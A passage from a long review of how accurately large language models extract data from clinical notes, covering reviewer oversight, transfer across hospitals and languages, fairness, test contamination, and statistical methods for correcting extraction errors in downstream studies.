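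Larger models seem to be less affected by changes in settings and prompts. Alwakeel and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the output, from 0 to 1.5, and put between zero and five worked examples in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models stayed at least 95% accurate throughout. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter models fell by 6 to 10 percentage points when the temperature exceeded 1.0 or the prompt had more than three examples. A low temperature suits extraction because it makes the answers more consistent, but it doesn't stop a model from copying the same wrong date every time.

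Switching to a new version of a model can change results more than changing any setting. Llama 3.0 8B had a mean accuracy of 83% on the CT reports, and Llama 3.1 8B had 91%. A registry that switched from one to the other halfway through would have different error rates in its earlier and later records. Murin's comparison of two sizes of GPT-5.4 also showed that changing the model can alter far more answers than rewording the prompt.

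Chen and colleagues recommend recording the exact model, prompt, format and settings for every run. Before any update, the team reruns a fixed set of notes, compares the answers with the old ones, and makes sure it can return to the earlier version. The comparison should cover individual answers as well as the total score, because an update can correct 20 errors and introduce 20 new ones without changing the total.

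### What human review costs and misses

In the bowel disease study, two residents, a fellow and a medical student each filled in the research fields for 20 patients. They searched the chart themselves for ten patients and reviewed and corrected MedGemma's answers for the other ten. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6 with MedGemma. At that rate, 1,000 patients would take about 60 hours instead of 157. Koevorden and colleagues report a similar drop, from 8.6 minutes to 1.9, but these are extraction times, so checking the output would probably add to the 1.9.

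Accuracy in the bowel disease study rose from 68% (142 of 207 answers) with manual review to 89% (185 of 207) with software assistance. The manual figure is easy to beat because the clinicians had so little time. Patients had a median of 279 notes each, and 9.4 minutes allows about two seconds per note, so the clinicians must have skimmed or searched. The reference answers also came from a single clinician. The result still suggests that people under time pressure do better when software finds the relevant passages for them, especially for facts scattered over several notes.

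Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that a value the model misses is invisible to the reviewer. The interface shows what the model found, and a reviewer who checks only that will approve an incomplete record. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to go back to the notes, which uses up some of the time saved.

Reviewers also accept wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

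There is little evidence on how well people catch errors when they compare extracted values with quoted sentences. This takes less judgement than reading a mammogram, so reviewers of extracted data may do much better than mammogram readers. The crowdworkers who adopted an LLM's labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were not domain experts. The bowel disease study doesn't separate the wrong values that clinicians accepted from the ones the model never showed them.

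The effect on a database could be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, checking the least certain tenth would raise accuracy from 90% to 94% if the reviewer corrected all 40 errors there, but only to 92% if the reviewer corrected half of them. A project team can measure the share of errors its reviewers correct by planting known wrong values among the answers they check.

The choice of reviewer can also matter. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, the model's answer matched a radiation oncologist's but not a medical physicist's in six cases, and the physicist's but not the oncologist's in one. The oncologist had used clinical experience to interpret ambiguous notes, so the two reviewers would have corrected different answers.

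Most of these checks will miss omissions, as well as errors that several models share, unless someone also reads a random sample of the notes behind the accepted answers. If a reviewer checks 300 independent answers this way and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. The reviewer should fill in the fields before seeing the model's answers.

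## Does measured accuracy hold at other hospitals, in other languages and for all patients?

Accuracy often falls when a system is used at another hospital, and it can fall at the original hospital as the notes change. Large models do well in several languages besides English. Few studies have tested enough people in each patient group to show whether these models are equally accurate for all patients.

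### Why a score may not transfer

Clinicians at different hospitals describe the same finding differently. Fu, Leung and colleagues (2020) compared brain scan reports from the Mayo Clinic and Tufts Medical Center in Boston in *Assessment of the impact of EHR heterogeneity for clinical research*. They were looking for silent strokes, which damage the brain without causing noticeable symptoms. Tufts reports were long, descriptive and standardised, while Mayo reports were short and definite but more varied in wording. Rules tuned to one hospital's phrases could easily miss those used at the other.

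The meaning of an abbreviation can depend on the specialty. "MS" usually means multiple sclerosis in a neurology clinic, but it can mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, in a cardiology clinic. Record software also affects how notes are divided into sections. *Assessing document section heterogeneity across multiple electronic health record systems* found that models trained to recognise sections in one record system had limited success in others. If a pipeline fails to recognise the family history section, it could record the mother's breast cancer as the patient's. The same problem can arise within a hospital when it replaces its software. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* cites a study of such a change at two Mayo sites, where note structure differed enough between the old and new systems to affect how well language software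 worked when moved from one to the other.

A system with the same recall and specificity at both hospitals can still have different precision at each if the condition is more common at one. Fu and colleagues found silent strokes in 12.5% of patients over 50 at Mayo and 7.4% at Tufts. Suppose a system with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 96% processes 10,000 reports from each hospital, one per patient.

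| | Mayo | Tufts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a silent stroke | 1,250 | 740 |
| True positives | 1,125 | 666 |
| False positives | 350 | 370 |
| Precision | 76% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The 12-point drop in precision comes entirely from the difference in prevalence. A team that saw only the two F1 scores might wrongly conclude that the system had trouble with Tufts reports.

### Tests on outside notes

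*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-20b to fill in cancer registry fields from pathology reports. Accuracy was 92.0% on reports from one Taiwanese hospital and 77.5% on 242 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection. When the researchers excluded fields that the older US reports don't cover, accuracy rose to 88.0%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from information missing from the US reports, though the US test also covered fewer cancers and fewer fields. The US reports are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, which would make both US figures too high.

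Fine-tuned models can overfit their training notes, as the drop in BERT's score on unseen i2b2 notes suggested. Training on several hospitals' notes helps. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned at a single site had an F1 for entities in the i2b2 notes of 0.801 in one experiment and 0.756 in another. A version trained across sites, without pooling their notes, reached 0.860.

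Accuracy doesn't always fall when models are tested on another hospital's notes. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, extracted COVID symptoms with two LLMs fine-tuned mainly on University of Minnesota notes. On Mayo notes, F1 for symptoms the patient had fell from 0.66 to 0.53 for LLaMA2-13B but rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for LLaMA3-8B. A rule-based system also improved, from 0.70 to 0.75. The 148 Mayo notes came from only ten patients and concerned acute COVID rather than lingering symptoms, so the test is weak evidence about Mayo notes in general.

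Narrow tasks with standard vocabulary probably transfer best. *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms* describes rules that extract three facts from hip replacement notes: the surgical approach, the method of fixing the implant and the materials of the joint surface. The rules written at Mayo remained accurate at two other hospitals, and correcting recurring local errors improved them.

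Most teams never test their models on reports from another hospital, or test them on very few. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a systematic review of work on breast cancer pathology reports, found only one study that validated its results across institutions. *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* used 60 reports from an outside hospital and found 70% accuracy on cancer stage. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80%.

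### The same hospital, a few years later

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around GPT-4.1-mini to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 older notes from a Boston health system, it detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.92. The researchers then ran it for three months in 2025 on 884 new notes from the same health system, without showing clinicians the results. F1 for current side effects fell to 0.72, and F1 for past ones was 0.79. The system's severity grades matched human review for 62% of the notes.

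Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to new note templates, a broader range of patients and more varied wording, but they didn't measure how much each contributed. The scores are also not fully comparable, because the first averages the F1 for "present" and the F1 for "absent", while the second pools labels for severity, cause and certainty. If side effects were rarer in the new notes, that alone would have lowered F1, as in the Tufts example. Still, a fall of about 20 points is large enough that a hospital should not rely on a test from several years ago.

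### Finnish, Dutch and other languages

The effect of language is hard to isolate because studies in different languages usually involve different notes and questions. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 LLMs on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages. One task, judging whether a statement follows from a clinical text, existed in English and in a full Russian translation, and every model did better in English. This is good evidence that language affects accuracy, though awkward translation could explain some of the gap, and the task isn't extraction. Spaanderman and colleagues gave models the same tumour task in English and Dutch. The best score was 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch, but human agreement was also lower on the Dutch reports (0.68 against 0.73).

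*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. For each question, the model received the patient's whole extracted record (median 1,792 words) and a list of possible answers. The table shows some of the results.

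| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Distill | 7 billion | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill | 32 billion | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill | 70 billion | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 91.1% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 95.3% |
| Llama-Poro-2, adapted to Finnish (955 questions) | 70 billion | 90.6% |

Larger models scored higher within each family, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 40 points, so a hospital can't choose a model by size alone. The Finnish-adapted models were no better than general ones. They also couldn't process long inputs, so the researchers scored them on fewer questions.

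The accuracy figures probably overstate how accurate the models would be in everyday use. A single oncologist answered 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 242 on which the two answers differed, which were presumably harder. If Llama 3.1 70B had answered 60% of those correctly, its accuracy on the full set would have been about 91%. An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers that the scoring software marked wrong and judged 48 of them clinically significant errors, or 2.9% of the answers to the remaining 1,685 questions.

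How a hospital installs a model can affect accuracy more than the language of the notes does. Storing Llama 3.1 70B's parameters with 4 bits each, to save memory, reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%. Storing them with 8 bits each, which normally preserves more detail, reduced it to 65.1%. The likely cause is a software problem, which only a test of the exact installation would reveal.

The Dutch evidence concerns much smaller models. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (Spiero, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) used short GP notes on 2,000 patients with chest infections. The models labelled each of nine signs and symptoms as "present", "absent" or "not reported". After fine-tuning on 1,600 notes, two Dutch BERT-type models, MedRoBERTa.nl and RobBERT, had average F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.69.

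Results were best for common findings such as fever and worst for rarely recorded ones such as chills and confusion. GPs had recorded chills as absent in only about 0.3% of patients, so the training notes contained roughly five examples of that answer. The scores are macro averages, so failure on one rare answer lowers them a lot.

Spiero and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.08 for prompted versions of the two models, but this isn't evidence against prompting in Dutch. They made these versions by attaching a text generator to each BERT-type model and training it on machine-translated medical conversations, and the resulting models mostly gave the same answer for every patient. A fair test would be to prompt a current LLM with the same notes.

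### Is accuracy the same for all patients?

Thakkar and colleagues compared accuracy by race and sex on the Minnesota notes. The table gives F1 for symptoms the patient had.

| Patients | LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Black | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Asian | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Male | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Female | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The gaps could be due to chance. The study gives no confidence intervals for them, and its percentages imply that the test set included only about ten Asian patients. The LLM's scores for men and for women are far above its overall F1 of 0.62 on the same test set, so the researchers must have calculated the overall score differently.

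The groups rank in the same order in both columns, so the rule-based system did worse for the same groups as the LLM, even though it learned nothing from the training patients. If the gaps are real, this suggests that they come partly from differences in the notes, the symptoms or the human annotation, and not only from something the LLM learned.

Other studies found smaller differences or none. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women. A 3-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, but some groups were very small. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital notes, found no significant difference in how much its method helped each demographic group. It included only a few dozen patients per group,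 and its developers warn that it could have missed a meaningful difference.

For comparison, a study would need about 430 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 95% and 90% accuracy. The evidence is therefore too limited to show whether extraction is fair. There is even less evidence on age, the patient's language and the amount of documentation. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was 96.4% accurate on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% accurate on the longest, but the patients and questions also differed.

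#### Biased models and unequal notes

A model is biased if its output for otherwise identical notes depends on who the patient is. Researchers can test for this by changing only the stated race or sex in a note and running the model again. This test can't detect unequal documentation, a separate problem in which some groups of patients have less thorough notes than others.

*Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) found that clinicians used simpler wording and fewer proper nouns in notes about patients who didn't speak English. Notes about women had more pronouns and slightly more hedging than notes about men. The study suggests these differences could make extraction less accurate for some groups, but it didn't measure accuracy by group.

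Clinicians may also leave things out of the notes. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a symptom, and clinicians record it for 90 in the first group and 70 in the second. A model that finds 95% of the recorded symptoms in both groups has equal recall when scored against the notes. But the extracted data will show the symptom for about 86 patients in the first group and 67 in the second. This gap can distort later research that compares the groups. Detecting it requires a source outside the notes, such as a questionnaire that patients fill in.

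### Has the model already seen the test?

A high score may partly reflect memorization if the model's training data included the test notes or their annotations, which are shared in collections such as n2c2 and MIMIC. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of this overlap.

One way to check whether models saw test cases during training is to compare their performance on cases from before and after their training data ends. *LiveMedBench* (Li and Li, 2026) did this with cases from online medical communities, and 84% of 38 models did worse on the later ones. However, the later cases may have been harder, and the models had to give medical advice, not extract data. Tests on clinical notes have found weaker signs of contamination. Wu and colleagues found little evidence of it for most of their tasks, though one medical model showed signs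 of having seen the 2018 n2c2 data. *EarlyDx* checked for contamination from its MIMIC notes and found no sign in an open model and a weak sign in two commercial models.

Another method is to keep part of the test private. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test based on medical consultations, released 30% of its cases and withheld the other 70%. To see how cheating would affect scores, the researchers built two systems that exploited the released cases. Both were nearly perfect on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed that pattern, which suggests they weren't exploiting the released cases. A hospital can guard against this problem more simply by testing models on its own unpublished notes.

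### How to check accuracy locally

The number of records to annotate depends on the margin of error. For a proportion p and a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of independent records is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose a hospital with Tufts's prevalence of 7.4% expects its system to be 90% accurate and wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points. It needs 385 reports, each from a different patient. But only about 28 of them will describe a silent stroke, so the margin for a recall of 90% would be about 11 points. Reducing the recall margin to 5 points takes 139 positive reports, which means annotating roughly 1,880 reports in all. At two minutes per report, that would take about 63 hours.

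Precision takes less work to measure than recall, because the team can sample only the reports that the system flagged. In this example, about 350 flagged reports would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Recall also depends on the cases the system missed, and a keyword search can help find these among the unflagged reports. The team reads a large share of the unflagged reports that contain a word such as "infarct" and a smaller random share of the others, then weights each group by its true size.

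*A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* similarly checked how accurately an LLM extracted heart artery narrowing from reports at another hospital. The researchers sampled 236 reports by severity, and two cardiologists independently redid all 4,248 labels. For the narrowings that matter most for treatment, the LLM's recall was 96% to 98% and its specificity was 99%.

A pilot of perhaps 50 records can show where to focus the remaining effort. Fields that require judgement, such as treatment response, need more records than plainly stated facts, such as the patient's sex. Rare conditions and fields that local templates handle differently also need more. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which patient groups to compare. A proportional sample will contain too few members of a small group,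 so the team should sample that group more heavily.

Accuracy also needs to be checked anew when a model is used in a new country. Flatiron again had two people abstract the same records for its British and German data (Seidl-Rathkopf, Schwarz and Viani, 2025, *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM-based extraction*).

*Validation is not enough* argues that a single validation can't guarantee later accuracy, because documentation, software and clinical routines keep changing. A hospital should repeat the check whenever it changes the model, prompt, note templates or record software. It also needs to check small samples regularly to catch unannounced changes. About 85 records are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, so a team that annotates 50 a month would probably notice such a fall within two months.

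The share of reports that the system flags is even easier to monitor, because it needs no annotation. In the silent stroke example, the system would flag 14.8% of reports at Mayo's prevalence and 10.4% at Tufts's. A sudden shift of that size within one hospital could mean that the patients have changed or the system has started to misread a new template. Reading a few dozen recent reports should show which.

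## How do extraction errors change the results of a study?

Extraction errors can shrink a real difference between two groups of patients, hide it, or create a difference that doesn't exist. The effect depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a study's findings are right. Having people check a random sample of the records can solve this problem, but collecting more records doesn't.

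### Equal error in both groups

Suppose researchers compare a new drug with an older one, and software searches the patients' notes for a bleeding complication. The true risk is 10% with the new drug and 5% with the older one, a risk ratio of 2.0. In both groups the software has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The risk it reports is:

observed risk = recall × true risk + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true risk)

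| | New drug | Older drug |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 5% |
| True cases found | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| False positives | 4.5% | 4.75% |
| Observed risk | 13.5% | 9.25% |

The observed risk ratio is 13.5/9.25, or 1.46, so a doubling of the risk looks like an increase of about half. False positives cause this dilution because the software finds true cases in the correct ratio of two to one but adds a similar number of false ones to each group. If the specificity were 100%, the observed risks would be 9.0% and 4.5%, and the ratio would still be 2.0 even though the software misses a tenth of the cases. When the outcome is uncommon, false positives therefore distort a risk ratio more than missed cases do, provided that the software misses the same proportion of cases in both groups.

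Misses shrink the risk difference. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1. Here that multiplier is 0.85, so a true difference of 5 percentage points is measured as 4.25.

Researchers who know both error rates can reverse the calculation:

true risk = (observed risk + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the new drug, this gives (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85, or 10%. But the correction is reliable only if both error rates are right for the group it is applied to.

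### Unequal error

Differential error occurs at different rates in the groups or outcomes that a study compares. Suppose both drugs actually carry a 10% risk and specificity is again 0.95, but recall is 0.95 for the new drug and 0.80 for the older one. Recall could differ in this way if doctors watch patients on the new drug more closely and describe complications more explicitly.

The observed risks are then 14.0% (9.5% true cases plus 4.5% false positives) and 12.5% (8.0% plus 4.5%). The new drug appears to cause 1.5 extra complications per 100 patients, all due to extraction errors. If the two recall figures were swapped, the new drug would look protective.

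Accuracy is similar in the two groups, at 95.0% and 93.5%, so it barely reveals the problem. Correcting both groups' risks with their average recall of 0.875 gives 10.9% and 9.1%, which widens the false gap from 1.5 percentage points to 1.8. Correcting each group's risk with its own recall gives 10% for both. Researchers therefore need error rates for each group they compare, which few of the studies in the previous section could measure precisely.

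### Why more data does not help

A larger dataset reduces random variation, but the software keeps making the same kinds of errors on the new records. The table shows what a study would typically report in the example of two equally risky drugs, where the true difference is zero.

| Patients per group | Apparent difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | −1.5 to 4.5 |
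| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 points | 1.2 to 1.8 |

The largest study would report a false difference with great confidence, although the smallest would correctly find no difference. A large study can also give a precise but wrong result when error rates are equal in both groups. With 100,000 patients per group, the confidence interval around the risk ratio of 1.46 would run from about 1.42 to 1.50, far from the true 2.0. This matters because researchers mostly use extraction software when they have too many records for people to read.

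Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found this pattern in real data from outside medicine. A language model with 7 billion parameters labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The errors were therefore in the explanatory variable rather than the outcome. The estimated pay gap was about 9% before correction and about 15% after. When Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, the uncorrected 95% interval never included the right value.

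The usual check of a sample of flagged postings would have found few mistakes. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it found. Better-paid jobs tended to have long postings that mentioned remote work only once. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

Clinical records could easily produce the same pattern. The sickest patients have the longest charts, and a chart of several hundred pages might mention a past drug only once. If software misses that drug mostly in very sick patients, the drug will look safer than it is. However, Farahat's result comes from one dataset. When errors are random and the exposure is rare, false positives usually distort the results more than missed exposures do.

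### Treating predictions as facts

The statistical problem of analysing a model's predictions as if they were observed outcomes is older than LLMs. Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020) called it post-prediction inference in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*. In a simulated example, a regression on the true outcomes gave a slope of 3.87 with a standard error of 0.14. The same regression on predicted outcomes gave a slope of 3.7 with a standard error of 0.068.

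The slope is only about 4% too low, but the standard error is half what it should be, as if the study had four times as much data. The 95% interval, 3.57 to 3.83, therefore excludes the slope estimated from the true outcomes. Predictions of a continuous outcome tend to vary less than the outcome itself, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Yes-or-no labels from clinical notes don't have this reduced variation, so bias is probably the larger concern with them. But their ordinary standard error still doesn't include uncertainty about how often the labels are wrong.

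Wang and colleagues proposed a way to correct for errors in predicted outcomes. Researchers model the relationship between true and predicted outcomes in records that have both, then use that model to simulate realistic outcomes for the remaining records. They repeat the simulation many times, fit a regression each time, and combine the results.

In *Revisiting inference after prediction*, Motwani and Witten (2023) showed that this correction generally estimates the wrong quantity. It works only under very strong conditions, such as when the prediction model is already correct on average for every combination of characteristics. In the example of unequal recall, 66% of the patients the software flagged across both drugs actually had the complication, as did 1.4% of those it didn't flag. Applying these two percentages to each drug group gives risks of 10.5% and 9.5%. A false difference of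 about one percentage point remains because the relationship between label and truth differs between the drugs, and a single model can't capture this.

### Similar accuracy, different findings

Two equally accurate models may not be interchangeable, because they can give different answers to the same questions. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Even among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

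Yang and Wang simulated a drug safety study with 10,000 patient notes. Three simulated annotators labelled whether each note recorded an adverse event, and a logistic regression estimated the effect of a new antibiotic. The true log odds ratio was 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events with the new drug, 1% with the comparator | 94% | 0.37 |
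| Misses 3% of events with the new drug, 30% with the comparator | 94% | 1.43 |

The true odds ratio is 2.7, but the two more accurate annotators give 1.4 and 4.2. Although they are equally accurate, the first makes the antibiotic look much safer than it is and the second makes it look much more dangerous. The least accurate annotator comes closest to the true effect on the log scale, by a small margin. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to show that a more accurate annotator can give a worse estimate, and the gap in recall is larger than most studies of clinical extraction have reported.

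They also repeated the analysis of two published studies, replacing the human labels with those of eight LLMs. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human graders had scored the pupils' essays. The original estimate of the programme's effect was 0.44. Using each model's scores instead gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, gpt-oss-120b, did not give the estimate closest to the original.

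The second study tested whether Russian state television links officials with good economic news more than with bad. The original estimate was positive, at about 0.24, but two of the eight models produced negative estimates. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120b, whose estimates had opposite signs, disagreed on half of the news items.

Whether a news item credits an official is a matter of interpretation, and the original labels came from crowdworkers, so nobody can be sure which version is right. The result is therefore more relevant to judgements, such as whether a patient responded to treatment, than to facts stated outright in a report.

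Yang and Wang recommend choosing the model in advance and repeating the main analysis with several others. Repeating the analysis can show that the findings depend on the extraction, but findings that stay the same could still be wrong, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Correcting a result with checked records

Prediction-powered inference starts from the model's answers for all the records and uses a smaller set of human answers to estimate how far off the result is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for a mean:

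estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The first term is the average of the model's answers, f, over N records that nobody has checked. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average difference between the model's answer and the human answer, y, over n checked records. For a yes-or-no question, each answer is 1 or 0, so the mean is the share of patients with the condition.

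Suppose a hospital has 20,400 notes, one per patient, and people check 400 chosen at random. The software has the same recall and specificity as in the first example, and the true risk is 10%.

| 400 checked notes | Human answers yes | Human answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Software answers yes | 36 | 18 |
| Software answers no | 4 | 342 |

The software gives 18 false positives and 4 false negatives, so the rectifier is (18 − 4)/400, or 3.5 percentage points. In the other 20,000 notes the software answers yes for 13.5%. The corrected estimate is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10.0%. A real sample would rarely match the true figures this neatly, and the confidence interval has to allow for that:

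estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software's answers, uncorrected | 13.5% | 13.0% to 14.0% |
| 400 human answers alone | 10.0% | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0% | 7.7% to 12.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 10.0% | 8.0% to 12.0% |

The uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, but it doesn't include the true risk. Prediction-powered inference is as precise here as having people read about 640 notes, so using the software's answers saves people from reading roughly 240 more.

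The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the software's answers by a weight in both terms of the estimator. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 uses the human answers alone. The data determine the best weight, about 0.64 in this example.

Tuning matters most for rare conditions. If the true risk were 1%, with recall and the 0.95 specificity unchanged, false positives would far outnumber true cases. The original method's interval would be more than twice as wide as the interval from the 400 human answers alone. The tuned version would set the weight to about 0.15 and give an interval roughly 7% narrower than the human answers alone would, so the software would add little to the estimate of how common the condition is.

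Applying the same correction separately to each group in a comparison also removes the false difference between the two equally risky drugs, because the checked notes show the errors in each group. But measuring a small difference takes many checked notes. To estimate the difference between those two drugs to within one percentage point, people would have to check about 4,300 notes per group with the original method and 3,200 with the tuned one, compared with about 6,900 without the software. These figures assume an almost unlimited supply of unchecked notes.

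#### What the checked sample must be like

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain that the method requires the checked records to come from the same population as the rest, which a random sample guarantees. The prediction model must not have been trained on the checked records, or its errors on them will be unusually small and the confidence interval will be too narrow. Using the checked notes to revise a prompt would cause the same problem. The software also has to return an answer for every record, so a safety filter that blocks certain notes can bias the result.

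Charts that a hospital has already reviewed for another purpose are seldom a random sample. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar problem with laboratory tests. Doctors are more likely to order an HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, when they suspect diabetes. Patients with a result therefore differ from those without one, in ways the record may not show. In simulations of this kind of selection, the correction methods sometimes produced too many false findings even where an analysis of the tested patients alone remained valid.

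The human answers also need to be right, so reviewers should not know which drug a patient took or what happened later, if the notes allow it. In the job postings, the relationship between pay and a person's coding of remote work was about three times as steep when the person could see the salary as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive.

### Design-based supervised learning

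Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions in which the outcome comes from text. Researchers first set the probability, π, that a human expert will review each document. This probability can vary between documents, as long as it is known and above zero for every one. For example, experts might check 20% of the notes that the software flagged and 1% of the others.

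They then divide the documents into several groups. For each group, they train a second model on the checked documents from the other groups. It predicts the human answer from the LLM's label and the patient's characteristics, so it can learn, for example, that the label is less reliable for one drug. Training on other groups prevents a document's own human answer from influencing its prediction, g. Next, they calculate a new outcome for every document:

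new outcome = g + (R/π) × (y − g)

R is 1 if an expert checked the document and 0 if not. An unchecked document keeps its prediction. The researchers then run their regression on the new outcomes.

The values for single documents can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose experts check 2% of the notes, so π = 0.02, and the second model predicts a 0.7 chance of a complication for a certain type of note. A checked note gets 0.7 + 50 × 0.3 = 15.7 if the expert finds a complication and 0.7 − 50 × 0.7 = −34.3 if not. If only 60% of these notes actually record a complication, the checked notes average −4.3 and the unchecked ones 0.7. The overall average is still the correct share, 0.02 × (−4.3) + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.6, because the correction from each checked note is multiplied by 50 to account for the notes that weren't checked.

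In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, Egami and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals included the true value only 40% of the time when label errors weren't corrected. They also tested the correction method on published text datasets, including one in which an LLM identified misinformation with 78% accuracy. The uncorrected interval for the share of misinformation included the true value in fewer than 1% of trials, while the interval corrected with 100 human labels included it in 96%. The correction reduced the typical error from 9.2 percentage points to 4.3. Using only the 100 human labels gave a typical error of 5.0 points, so the human labels alone accounted for most of the improvement.

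In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested both methods on three social science datasets, using newer models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. With ordinary yes-or-no style labels, the untuned prediction-powered correction had a larger typical error than human labels alone in at least seven of nine comparisons. Design-based supervised learning did better than human labels alone in all nine, by 7% to 18%.

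Keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its chosen label reduced the error by 3% to 21% for the prediction-powered correction and by 1% to 4% for design-based supervised learning. Hospitals could easily store a probability alongside each extracted value.

In one dataset of protest events, the uncorrected estimates were closer to the truth than the corrected ones for all three models. Correction replaces bias with random error, and with only 450 human labels the random error was larger than the bias. But researchers need human labels to tell whether their uncorrected estimate is the closer one, and an uncorrected interval doesn't allow for the bias.

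### Correcting a survival model without the notes

Many researchers buy extracted data from a company and never see the notes or the checked sample, so they can't use either method. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) offers a correction that needs only a few summary figures from the company. It applies to the Cox model, the standard method for relating patients' characteristics to how soon an event such as death occurs. The model's coefficients are log hazard ratios, so a coefficient of 0.50 means that the event occurs at e^0.50, or 1.65, times the rate in otherwise similar patients.

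The company takes its checked sample and regresses the true value of each variable on all the extracted values. The slopes form a calibration matrix, B. The researcher fits an ordinary Cox model to the extracted data and then calculates:

corrected coefficients = (Bᵀ)⁻¹ × naive coefficients

With one variable, the correction divides the naive coefficient by B. If B = 0.8, patients whose extracted values differ by one unit have true values that differ by 0.8 on average. A naive log hazard ratio of 0.40 then becomes 0.40/0.8 = 0.50, which raises the hazard ratio from 1.49 to 1.65.

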